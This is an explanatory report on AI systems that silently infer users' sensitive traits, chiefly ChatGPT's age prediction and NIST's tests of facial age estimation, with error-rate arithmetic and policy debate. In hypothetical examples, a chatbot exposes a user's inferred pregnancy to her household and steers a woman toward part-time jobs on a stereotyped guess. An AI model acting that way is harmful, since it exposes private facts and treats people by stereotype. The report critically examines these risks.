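# AI agents that silently infer their users' sensitive traits

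## How a system guesses a trait and how the guess can go wrong

Trait inference means estimating a personal attribute, such as age, gender, ethnicity or political leaning, from other data about a person. Social networks and video sites use it, as do chatbot companies, whose users supply long stretches of their own writing. Some of these attributes are sensitive, meaning that disclosing or misusing them can harm the person or that the law gives them special protection. An inference is silent when nobody tells the person about it at the time.

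In November 2025, Character.AI, a service on which people talk with AI-generated characters, warned an 18-year-old paying subscriber that the account would lose its chats within a week. Character.AI was treating the account as a minor's, although the subscriber had a 2007 birth date. PiunikaWeb (2025) collected this complaint and similar ones, including one from an adult who got the pop-up asking for proof of age but could not find the tab for submitting it.

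### From signal to correction

The two complaints concern different parts of one process. Its stages are, in order, a signal, an estimate, a threshold, an action, a notice and a correction, and the process can fail at any of them.

A system guesses a trait from raw data called signals. On Instagram, the signals for age include birthday posts, mentions of school, the posts a person lingers on, the person's friends and the hours when they log in, according to ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026). Meta, which owns Instagram, also runs software over users' photographs to look for cues such as height and bone structure, and YouTube uses watch histories. All of this evidence is circumstantial. Being offline during school hours suggests that a user is of school age, but a teacher is offline then too, and also posts about school.

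A model then turns the signals into an estimate, which may be an age in years, a probability that the user is under 18, or a yes or no. The estimate has no consequences until somebody chooses a threshold, the value at which the service starts to treat a person as too young. According to BSI, the British standards body, the international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), separates the decision about whether a person meets an age condition from the method behind it. A company can therefore double the number of adults it flags by changing the threshold and leaving the model as it is.

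Users feel the effect of a guess when the system acts on it by filtering content, blocking a feature or removing an account. Ruchica S reports in *Instagram's AI Thinks You're a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?* that Instagram can move an account into its teen mode even when the birthday on file makes the holder an adult. One wrong guess can also set off several more checks. Under Meta's consent judgment with US state attorneys general, dated 26 August 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), Meta will check the ages of a user's friends whenever it removes the user as under 13.

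If a system notifies users at all, it may not tell them that it made a guess. Android Central's *YouTube's age verification system is back to calling adults kids* reproduces the message that adults saw after YouTube flagged them: "We've changed some of your settings. We couldn't verify that you're an adult." A viewer could easily think the problem was a missing document. Some who complained said their accounts were more than 18 years old.

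Correcting a wrong guess usually requires the user to hand over more data. ChatGPT users whom OpenAI wrongly places in its teen version can upload a government ID and a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. A PiunikaWeb (2025) report describes a subscriber who asked why paying by credit card had not already shown that they were an adult. Others objected to providing the data; TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes one who would rather cancel the subscription than send a selfie.

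Users also mostly correct one kind of error. An adult mistaken for a minor loses features and complains, but a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult has no reason to. Complaints therefore give a company very little information about the minors it misclassifies.

The same asymmetry explains why services make so many inferences without telling users. Services tend to notify people only when they restrict an account, so those they leave alone don't learn that the model has estimated their ages too. In *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Greene (2026) makes a central objection that Meta must estimate every adult's age to find the minors. Users who read a help page or privacy policy may learn that such estimates occur, but not whether one has just been made about them. By contrast, players on Roblox, a gaming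 platform, know when their age is being checked because they are asked for a video selfie before they may chat with others.

### Inference, identification and verification

A system can infer a person's traits without identifying them. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains the technical difference for faces. Developers train an age estimator on photographs of people whose ages are known. It estimates an age from a single picture, which the operator can then delete. Developers train face recognition on pairs of photographs with identity labels, and it needs an earlier image, from a passport or a database, to compare with the new one. Meta makes the same distinction, saying its photo analysis estimates a general age without identifying anyone.

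That assurance is weaker on a service with logins, because the operator of a chatbot already knows whose account it is and can store an estimated age, religion or state of health under the account holder's name.

Verification establishes a fact from a document or record. A passport check can confirm a date of birth, which analysis of someone's face or prose cannot do. But an ordinary identity document also carries a name and a photograph, so a user who wants to correct an inference may have to reveal who they are. The ISO/IEC standard allows for systems that determine whether a person is old enough without a full identity check.

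Sources in this field use the same terms to mean different things. The umbrella term is "age assurance", which covers verification, estimation and inference in 5Rights Foundation's *ISO/IEC 27566-1*. *A guide to ISO 27566-1* (Chen, 2025) describes the standard's "estimation" as the analysis of biological or behavioural characteristics, so it includes both face scans and the study of someone's browsing. It is clearer to keep "age estimation" for faces and voices, and to use OpenAI's term "age prediction" for guesses from behaviour and account data. "Age inference" has a narrow meaning in the standard, which is a deduction from a verified fact. Paravision, a vendor, gives the examples of a credit card and a marriage certificate. A model that guesses from homework questions that a user is fifteen is inferring a trait in the ordinary sense, but under the standard this is "estimation". NIST uses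 "age verification" for software that analyses a face and returns a yes or no, even though the process involves no document and the answer is still a guess.

### A classifier with one job, and a chatbot that guesses in passing

Most of the systems described so far contain a dedicated classifier, a model built to estimate one attribute, such as age. Engineers can log its output, managers can set its threshold, and auditors can measure its error rate if they have people of known age to test it on.

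A language model, the program that generates a chatbot's replies, can guess a trait without any of this. Its developers train it to continue text plausibly, and a plausible reply depends on who seems to be asking. Suppose a user asks for a savings plan and mentions a dormitory and a night shift. If the model writes its reply for a young person with a small income, it has guessed the user's age and income, even if no database stores either guess. Researchers call it implicit personalization when a model changes its answer because of traits that it has guessed and the user has not stated.

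In such a case, most of the steps from signal to correction are missing. No one has set a threshold. The action is the wording of the reply, so there is no separate event to trigger a notice, and the user has no setting to correct. The user also cannot see what the chatbot would have told someone else. An outsider can find out with a matched-pair test, which involves sending the same request twice, changing only the cue to the trait, and comparing the replies. The test takes many trials because a chatbot's answers vary even when the request is identical, and an ordinary user is unlikely to run it in the middle of a conversation.

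Both kinds of guess can occur in one product. ChatGPT has an age predictor that decides which version of the service an account gets, and the language model that writes the replies can also pick up cues to age, gender or other traits. Users can correct the predictor by proving their age, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the company will then stop running age prediction on their accounts. The language model may still respond to cues in what they write.

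### Measuring the errors

When a system guesses a user's age to apply a limit of 18, it can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. The first error rate is the share of all minors whom the system classes as adults, and the second is the share of all adults whom it classes as minors.

"False positive" has two opposite meanings in age checks. Hanaoka and colleagues at NIST use it for a minor passed as an adult, because their test asks whether a person is old enough. The term has the same meaning in the targets in Meta's settlement, as ABC News describes them. *Age Verification Failures* (2026), from the face-recognition vendor CaraComp, applies it to an adult flagged as a child. A company that advertises a false positive rate of 1% might therefore mean that it passes few children as adults or that it flags few adults as children, and the figure is useless until the reader knows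 which.

Developers of age estimators often quote a different figure, the mean absolute error. For N people,

mean absolute error = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − true age|

Mean absolute error is the average gap in years between the estimated age and the true age, and it ignores direction. If one estimator always guesses three years too low and another always guesses three years too high, both have a mean absolute error of 3. The first estimates a 17-year-old's age as 14 and the second as 20, so at a threshold of 18 the second passes every 17-year-old as an adult. This is why Hanaoka and colleagues consider the measure unsuitable for judging age checks. Roblox's chief safety officer has said that its system can place people between about 5 and 25 within one or two years of their true age, PBS reports. Even an error that small may classify a 17-year-old as 19.

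The usual remedy is a challenge age, a cut-off set above the legal one. For a legal limit of 18 it is commonly 25, so anyone with an estimated age of 25 or more passes and everyone else must give further proof. A 17-year-old then passes only if the estimate is at least eight years too high. But even with a perfect estimator, every customer aged 18 to 24 would have to give further proof. NIST still counts these cases as errors. It rejects the argument that young adults should expect the inconvenience, reasoning that a challenge policy exists only because the technology is imperfect.

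### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot company has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. Its age classifier misses 10% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors. It therefore misses 10,000 minors and flags the other 90,000, along with 45,000 of the 900,000 adults. A third of the 135,000 flagged accounts belong to adults.

Now give the same classifier to a company with the same number of accounts, only 2% of which belong to minors. It flags 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so 73% of the people it flags are adults. The classifier is no worse than before. There are simply fewer minors to find and more adults to get wrong. If p is the share of minors, m the share of minors missed and f the share of adults flagged, then

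share of adults among those flagged = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p(1 − m)]

To estimate how many of its own flags will be wrong, a company therefore needs p as well as the error rate from a test laboratory. A service that has never verified anyone's age can only guess at p.

Overall accuracy, the share of all accounts that the system classifies correctly, is an even poorer guide. It is 94.5% for the first company and 94.9% for the second, even though most of the second company's flags are wrong. The second company could reach 98% by labelling every user an adult.

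Errors can also fall more heavily on one group without changing the overall error rate. Suppose that 100,000 of the first company's 900,000 adults belong to a group whose writing resembles that of teenagers in the training data, and that the classifier flags 17% of them and 3.5% of the other adults. It then wrongly flags 17,000 adults in the group and 28,000 others, the same total of 45,000 as before. The overall rate is still 5% and the accuracy still 94.5%, but members of the smaller group are almost five times as likely to lose features or be asked for ID. Similar gaps appear in real tests. At a challenge age of 25, one algorithm that Hanaoka and colleagues examined wrongly passed 84% of 17-year-old men born in West Africa and 6% of those born in Eastern Europe.

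If the company keeps the same model, moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The example below shows the first company at its original threshold and at two other invented ones.

| Setting | Minors missed | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Adults among those flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags readily | 2,000 | 98,000 | 135,000 | 58% | 86.3% |
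| Original | 10,000 | 90,000 | 45,000 | 33% | 94.5% |
| Flags rarely | 40,000 | 60,000 | 9,000 | 13% | 95.1% |

The most "accurate" setting misses 40% of the minors. Real systems have the same tradeoff between missing minors and stopping adults. For one of the algorithms in NIST's tests, raising the challenge age from 22 to 31 cut the weighted rate of minors passed as adults from 6.9% to 0.3%, but raised the rate of adults stopped from 4.7% to 19.9%. The right setting depends on how much harm each error does, so it cannot be determined from statistics. OpenAI has said publicly that it puts the safety of teenagers ahead of privacy and freedom when these principles conflict.

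### When the guess is right

All these measures count a correct guess as a success, but a correct guess can still do harm by exposing something the user has kept private. Suppose a user has told nobody that she is pregnant, and a chatbot infers it from her questions about nausea and vitamins. If it then starts including prenatal advice in its replies on a tablet the whole household shares, it exposes her pregnancy to them.

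Stereotyping can lead a system astray even when it guesses the trait correctly. A chatbot may correctly infer that a user is a woman, then wrongly assume she wants part-time work and steer her towards part-time posts when she asks about careers in engineering. An audit of how often the system gets gender right would record no error in this conversation.

Age is in some ways the easiest trait to defend guessing, because law and custom already treat people differently at 18. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a chatbot should answer a 15-year-old differently from an adult. It is much harder to justify basing a savings plan on a guess about the user's ethnicity or religion, however accurate the guess is.

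## ChatGPT's age prediction

On 16 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to predict whether a ChatGPT user was over or under 18. The month before, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April, had sued the company. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in adults, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. Under OpenAI's plan, minors would get a version of the chatbot that would not flirt with them or discuss suicide, even in fiction. If a minor seemed suicidal, the company would try to reach the parents. If it couldn't reach them and the danger was imminent, it would call the authorities. OpenAI conceded that the system would sometimes struggle to predict age, and called parental controls the most reliable tool for families in the meantime.

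A month later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults starting in December. When Fortune (2025) asked for comment, OpenAI said it was building an age predictor and would treat users as under 18 if it could not confidently confirm their age. The predictor was meant to soften some conversations for teenagers, but it would now also have to keep them out of a product made for adults, where mistakes would matter more.

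OpenAI switched on age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and planned to add the EU some weeks later. It delayed ChatGPT's adult mode first to early 2026 and then again in March. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists several reasons, including that investors saw little money in it, that models also produced illegal sexual scenarios, and the age predictor's error rate. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the feature, partly because they expected minors to get access to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

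The teen version, by contrast, became a named product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 and expected to finish the rollout within two weeks, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) gives 8 September as the date for full availability in Australia.

Legal pressure to guess ages grew over the same period. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* that by October 2026 OpenAI faced at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled users' delusions and contributed to self-harm or suicide. In March, The Next Web had counted at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires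 operators to have a procedure for suicidal users and to take measures against sexually explicit output for users they know to be minors. A company that never tries to learn its users' ages may therefore escape the second duty. Social media platforms in Australia cannot avoid their duty this way. Since December 2025, they have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Meta has blocked more than 750,000 accounts under the rule, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

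### What goes into the guess

OpenAI names five kinds of signal. Its help page lists the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account, and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the post that announced the rollout, adds the user's stated age. OpenAI has not published the weight of each signal, the threshold, or the type of model. It says running the predictor on live accounts helps it learn which signals improve accuracy.

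Each signal is weak by itself. Even the oldest accounts can belong to minors, because ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 and accepts users from the age of 13. Someone who joined at 13 in the first week is still 17 in early December 2026. A new account contains almost no evidence of its owner's age. Topics are more informative, but parents and teachers also ask about homework. To use topics, OpenAI's software has to classify what people write about, which includes their illnesses and marriages.

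Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into the teen version, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains. An adult birth date is only one signal among several, and the predictor can override it. This difference is sensible because many 15-year-olds have a reason to pretend to be adults, and few adults have a reason to do the reverse.

OpenAI has given three descriptions of how ChatGPT treats users whose age is in doubt. In September 2025 it said it would default to the under-18 experience whenever it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information. The January 2026 post promised "a safer experience" in the same circumstances. By October 2026, OpenAI was telling Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that a prediction could take up to two weeks, and that users meanwhile got added protections weaker than those of ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI has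 incomplete information about a new user who enters a false adult birth date, so that user would start in the teen version under the September 2025 description but outside it under the October 2026 one.

### What changes, and what the user hears about it

ChatGPT for Teens runs inside the ordinary app. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment from the research arm of the family-media group Common Sense Media, describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. The classifiers and settings reduce graphic violence, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and content that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards. Teenagers cannot turn the content filter off. OpenAI also instructs the model not to use romantic language or imply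 that it has feelings. A Study mode for schoolwork gives hints and questions instead of answers, and a parent who has linked an account can schedule it for certain hours.

The teen version carries no advertising. The Institute's testers saw no ads when they opened free accounts with an age of 13, although the chatbot often recommended products with photographs, prices and links. The Institute found that OpenAI promises an ad-free teen version in its help articles but not in its legal documents. The protection also depends on the age predictor, because a 15-year-old in the adult version can receive ads, and personalized ads can draw on what the user has told the chatbot. On free accounts, OpenAI can therefore earn advertising money from a minor it classifies as an adult and loses that money on an adult it classifies as a minor. Nothing suggests that the company sets its threshold with this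 in mind, but the incentive is a reason to want figures from someone outside the company.

When OpenAI moves a user from the adult version of ChatGPT to the teen version, the user gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age. This is better notice than many services give. Users can also see in their account settings whether they are categorized as under 18 or as 18 and over. But they will only look if they know the category exists, and OpenAI's description of the notice covers only accounts that change category.

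OpenAI warns people that it may be treating a minor as an adult in one situation. When it concludes that the owner of a teen account has turned 18, it notifies the owner about a week before removing the protections, and also notifies any linked parent. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, a user who is still under 18 can start age verification to keep the protections. A parent who spots the mistake cannot do this for the child. The parent's link to the account and the safety alerts end at the transition, so correcting the mistake depends on the teenager asking to have the restrictions put back. A minor who signed up with a false adult birth date never goes through this transition, so no one is warned.

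### The reported error rates

The only specific figure for minors misclassified as adults comes from a leak. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. About 100 million minors were using ChatGPT every week, so that rate would mean about 12 million misclassified users. OpenAI told the Journal that its predictor performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

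The figure of 12 million is based on all 100 million minors depending on the predictor, but those who gave their true age at sign-up are already in the teen version. If half of the minors gave their true age, a 12% miss rate among the rest would let through 6 million. The 12% rate may also be misleading. If OpenAI's test included teenagers who had stated their age honestly, the predictor had an easy clue for them, and its miss rate among teenagers who lied would have been higher. Secondhand accounts of the Journal's figure don't make clear which group OpenAI measured.

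A second figure, from the Financial Times, is even harder to use. The Next Web repeats it as an internal error rate of about 10%, but doesn't say whether minors were misclassified as adults or adults as minors. It might be an updated or rounded version of the Journal's 12%, or a rate for all users.

OpenAI has not published a newer figure, the share of adults it treats as minors, or a breakdown of either error by sex, language, country or any other group. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, of whom perhaps 900 million were adults, so each percentage point of adults wrongly flagged would mean about 9 million people. Without a breakdown, nobody outside the company can tell whether the predictor is more likely to flag adults who write simple English because it is their second language, or adults who have gone back to school at 35. The under-18 evaluations that OpenAI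 has added to its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, measure how well a model's replies meet the standards for teenagers, not how well the predictor identifies teenagers.

OpenAI could easily supply part of the missing evidence by publishing how many adults have proved their age after the predictor moved them to the teen version. This would be a minimum count of adults misclassified as minors, since some put up with the teen version or leave. Measuring how often the predictor mistakes minors for adults would require a sample of users whose ages OpenAI had established independently. The sample would have to include minors who had claimed to be adults, and they are the hardest to recruit.

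### A test with false birth dates

Between 25 August and 28 September 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's new teen features, including the age predictor. Testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camp, middle-school coursework and needing a parent's permission. Eventually they said outright that they were 13 and in middle school.

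None of the accounts moved to the teen version, and ChatGPT did not ask the testers to verify their age. Yet its replies reflected what they had told it. Fowler, who writes for the Institute, quotes one that began, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." The language model was adjusting its answers to a 13-year-old while the separate age predictor still classed the account as an adult's. The Institute worries that a parent who sees such a reply will assume the teen protections are on.

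OpenAI replied that the test was based on a misunderstanding of the design. It told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals and does not simply accept a user's stated age. This is reasonable when the only evidence is one sentence, because "I'm 13" may come from a novelist's draft, a message pasted in by a worried father, or a joke, and a predictor that acted on it at once would put many adults in the teen version. The testers, however, stated their age repeatedly and discussed matching topics for a week. OpenAI also accepts a stated age of 13 immediately on the sign-up form. When a user repeatedly gives that age in conversation, the company could at least ask them to confirm it, which would take a misjudged adult a few seconds.

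The test lasted only seven days, well within the two-week period, which makes it weaker evidence of a permanent failure. The accounts might have switched on the tenth day. The test also used only a few accounts, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they were run by testers following a plan, whose habits of use may have looked adult in ways they did not control. The result therefore cannot provide an error rate to compare with the Journal's 12%. It does show that an account can display strong and explicit evidence of a 13-year-old user for a week without being switched. A teenager who opened a new account every two weeks might never reach the end of the period. OpenAI's help page on age prediction does not mention the two-week period, so a parent could not have known to expect the delay.

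The Institute and OpenAI also differ on whether accounts have extra protection while they are being assessed. The Institute saw no added safeguards when testers revealed their age, whereas OpenAI says there is some extra protection. Both could be true if the protection applied from the first day, because testers watching for a change would not have seen one.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disputes much of the rest of the assessment, particularly the tests of parental alerts. The article notes that Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it rates. This conflict of interest would more naturally lead to a lenient rating than to the "unacceptable risk" rating that OpenAI received.

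### An adult tries to correct the guess

An adult who gets the email and the prompt can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections without verifying her age. If she writes crime fiction, however, the chatbot may no longer role-play violent scenes with her. To get the adult version back, she has to verify her age through Persona.

Persona asks the user for a live selfie, a photograph of a government ID, or both, depending on the country. In Italy it may ask for both. The ID must show her full name, date of birth and photograph, but she may cover the document number. If she sends both, Persona checks that her face matches the photograph on the ID. If she sends only a selfie, Persona estimates her age from her face, which replaces ChatGPT's guess with another guess. Tests of facial age estimation can show how accurate that second guess is.

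OpenAI says that Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days of verification and that OpenAI never sees either. OpenAI does receive a date of birth or an age prediction, which is somewhat more than the yes or no that TechRadar described when the system was new. In return, the company removes the teen protections and stops predicting the user's age.

Not everyone can verify their age this way. According to OpenAI's help page, adults can verify at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version. Other users must check whether their account has the option, and some accounts do not. OpenAI also warned there of a fault in the mobile apps that showed a "Verify age" button to people who could not use it. In January, OpenAI had promised that users wrongly placed in the under-18 experience would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age, but adults whose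 accounts have been in the teen version from the start have no such way if they see no working button.

Verifying one's age stops OpenAI from predicting it, but the settings do not offer verification to accounts that OpenAI already classes as adult. A correctly classified adult who objects to the prediction itself must instead email the company's privacy address. The predictor can keep examining the account and may later classify it differently.

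### What happens to the documents

Handing over an ID carries a risk that deleting it later may not remove. In September 2026 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that a criminal service was selling scans of more than 153 million driver's licences from the United States and Canada. He traced the images to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks documents for car-rental firms, shops and cannabis dispensaries, and sells online age verification. The sellers said they had been copying new scans for more than a year. Masnick (2026), in *age assurance*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt, writes that their stock grew by nearly 400,000 licences in one day.

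Deleting documents within seven days, as promised, limits what an intruder can find on the day of a break-in. It does little against one who stays inside the system and copies each document as it arrives, as the IDScan.net thieves apparently did. That breach was at IDScan.net, not Persona, and many of the stolen scans came from shop counters rather than websites.

Masnick links the theft to earlier ones, including a 2025 leak of government IDs that users of the chat service Discord had submitted to an outside contractor, and a 2024 breach at a verification firm that served Uber and TikTok. He concludes that no form of age verification is safe. His examples don't fully support this, since they mostly involve companies that held images of documents. A check that ran on the user's own phone and sent out only "over 18" would leave no collection of images to steal, but OpenAI does not offer one.

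### How other companies guess

The signals depend on what each company can observe. Google relies on what people watch on YouTube, and Meta combines viewing with friendships, posts and photographs. Character.AI, which closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, has the data most similar to OpenAI's because its users also talk to a chatbot. Character.AI built its own age model and combines it with outside checks, including Persona's. Mistaking an adult for a minor harms the adult more there than on ChatGPT, because it takes away the conversations that are the main point of the service.

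Users can correct a wrong age in similar ways on Meta's services and ChatGPT. Meta accepts ID documents and promises to delete them within 30 days, while Persona promises to delete those of ChatGPT users within seven. The companies differ more sharply in outside oversight. ABC News reported that Meta's settlement with the states gives it a year to refine its approach, requires regular outside audits of how well its age checks work, and sets specific targets for minors passed as adults. OpenAI has published no target for minors passed as adults or adults mistaken for minors.

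### Guessing or asking everyone

The strongest argument for OpenAI's approach is that the alternatives are worse. A sign-up form that asks users their age is free, but it stops only minors who answer truthfully. Requiring ID from everyone would catch far more minors, but it would mean collecting documents or face scans from hundreds of millions of adults, many of whom have no other reason to identify themselves to a chatbot, and some of whom have no documents. With a predictor, most adults don't have to prove their age, because OpenAI asks for proof only from the users it flags. OpenAI has called even this limited use of ID a "privacy compromise for adults" but defended it as a worthy one. If a predictor misses 12% of the minors who lied about their age, which is the Journal's figure, it still catches the other 88%, all of whom would get past the form alone.

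The Youth AI Safety Institute draws the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. It wants OpenAI to treat every user as underage until they verify that they are an adult, and to keep known teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. This would remove the two-week gap. It would also require every adult who wanted the full service to go through Persona or a similar company, and the IDScan.net theft suggests how valuable such a collection of data might be to criminals.

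Privacy advocates object to the age predictions as well as to the documents, and Greene's objection to Meta's estimates of adults' ages applies to OpenAI too. Biometric Update, a trade publication, argues that if OpenAI can predict ages from data it already held, it probably knew how old its users were all along and served minors adult content regardless. But having the chat logs doesn't mean OpenAI had trained and tested a model to estimate age from them. Still, OpenAI held the logs for years before it examined them for signs of age, and it began doing so only after a bereaved family had sued.

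The value of a correct guess also depends on how much the teen version helps teenagers, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the Institute's tests, ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play both before and after the August launch. The Institute also tested 201 prompts that psychiatrists had decided in advance should get a reply pointing to help. The share of replies that urged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% before the launch to 94% after it, while the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent produced no alert, even after up to an hour of explicit talk about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI replied that alerts start only about three hours after the accounts are linked, but the Institute found that some, though not all, of its accounts had been linked for longer than that. The Institute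 acknowledges that the underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds of testing.

Those comparisons used teen accounts both times, so they do not measure how much worse off a 15-year-old is in the adult version, which is the harm the predictor exists to prevent. When OpenAI was planning to sell erotica, the difference was plain, and a 12% miss rate was close to disqualifying. Now that OpenAI has shelved the adult mode, a teenager the predictor misses mainly loses a content filter, some study tools, the ban on ads and the chance that a parent will be alerted. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor can discuss fewer subjects and may have to hand over a copy of their passport. OpenAI has the data to count how many people are in each group.

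## Facial age estimation in NIST's tests

An adult whom ChatGPT has wrongly placed in its teen version can send Persona a selfie, which is quicker than finding a passport and reveals less, but this only helps if the estimate from the face is better than the predictor's guess. The best public evidence on such estimates comes from NIST, which has accepted age-estimation software for testing since September 2023. Persona is not among the 20 developers in the August 2025 edition of NIST's report, so the results show what this kind of software can do but not how well ChatGPT's selfie check works.

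### From a face to a number

In *Explaining facial age estimation*, Rijo (2026) divides the process into four steps. The software finds the face in the picture, checks that a living person is in front of the camera, estimates the age, and compares the estimate with a threshold.

Developers train a neural network to estimate age by adjusting its internal settings until its estimates come closer to the known ages of people in photos. The network relies on whatever image features reduced its errors during training, which can include lighting or a beard, rather than on features the developers specified, such as wrinkles or a particular jawline.

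The same face therefore gets different age estimates in different photographs. Hanaoka and colleagues tested this on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000 in nearly the same pose. The estimates changed by one to three years on average from one picture to the next, depending on the algorithm, though the pictures were usually taken only a day apart. The team also tested a one-minute phone video of one of its members, who was 58. The estimates varied even while he sat still, varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

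Some errors recur for the same person. All six algorithms in the first round overestimated Kalina's age by about five years, year after year, and NIST doesn't know why. Taking another selfie can fix a bad estimate caused by poor light, but it probably won't help much for an adult whose age the software consistently underestimates.

### How NIST runs the test

Developers voluntarily submit compiled programs to NIST, free of charge. NIST runs the programs on its own computers, using photographs the developers have never seen, and evaluates the age estimates without examining how the programs produce them. The programs are prototypes and may differ from the products on sale. By August 2025, NIST had results for 33 of them.

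The photographs come from four sets of US government records, about 11.5 million pictures in all.

| Photographs | Number | Source | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | US consulates in Mexico | Mostly taken live, subjects of all ages |
| Border crossing | 2.7 million | Webcams at US entry points | Often badly lit or at an angle |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | US police, after arrest | Sharp and standardized |
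| Immigration application | 1.1 million | US immigration offices | Frontal, plain background, no glasses |

Government records supply each person's age and, for some, sex and country of birth. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and sorts 34 countries into six regions: East and West Africa, Eastern Europe, and East, South and South-East Asia. It leaves out countries with a long history of immigration from other continents, such as the United States, Britain and France, because birth there is a weak guide to ancestry. The regional figures therefore don't directly cover people such as a Black woman born in Chicago or an Asian man born in London, although many chatbot users are like them.

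### Average error and the age gate

NIST first tested facial age estimation software in 2014, using visa photographs. When it ran the 2024 entrants on the same photographs, the best mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years to 3.1, and five of the six new algorithms beat the 2014 leader, as Hanaoka and colleagues reported in the first edition of NIST's report. An entry from Regula, a company that makes identity-checking technology, lowered the best error to 2.6 years in July 2025. These figures are averages, and none of the six 2024 algorithms came closer to the person's true age than the 2014 leader on more than 61% of the photographs.

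Vendors like to quote average error, which doesn't show how often an algorithm makes the large overestimates that let minors through an age gate. For girls aged 14 to 17 in the immigration photographs, NIST found the same mean absolute error, 3.7 years, for algorithms from CyberLink, the Czech Technical University and Unissey. But CyberLink's estimated that 2.3% of the girls were 25 or over, compared with 10.0% for the Czech algorithm and 12.7% for Unissey's. An age gate that required an estimate of at least 25 would therefore pass more than five times as many of these girls with Unissey's algorithm as with CyberLink's.

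A vendor can also choose which group's average error to quote. In Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, the chief executive of Yoti, a British age-checking company, cites an error of 1.71 years. That figure is for white men aged 18 to 30 in high-resolution mugshots, who are neither minors nor among the groups whose ages are usually difficult for this software to estimate. It also relies on race labels in police records, which NIST had set aside as unreliable in its August 2025 report.

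### Seventeen-year-olds who look 25

For a service with an age limit of 18 and a challenge age of 25, the most useful number is the share of 17-year-olds whom the software estimates at 25 or over, because they pass as adults with no further check. Hanaoka and colleagues report this share for the immigration photographs, averaged over both sexes and all six regions. The best algorithm, which the French company Idemia submitted in June 2025, passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds. The worst, from the Chinese company Hangzhuo AIlu, passed 52.2%, and the median was 7.8%.

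Age checks stop younger teenagers more easily than older ones. Idemia's algorithm passed 0.1% of 14-year-olds, and Yoti's July 2025 entry passed 1.0% of 14-year-olds and 6.7% of 17-year-olds. A vendor that reports a single pass rate for everyone under 18 can therefore lower it by testing more 14-year-olds.

NIST tries to deal with this by publishing a weighted rate, which it calls "ineffectiveness":

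ineffectiveness = Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ × FPRᵢ) / Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ)

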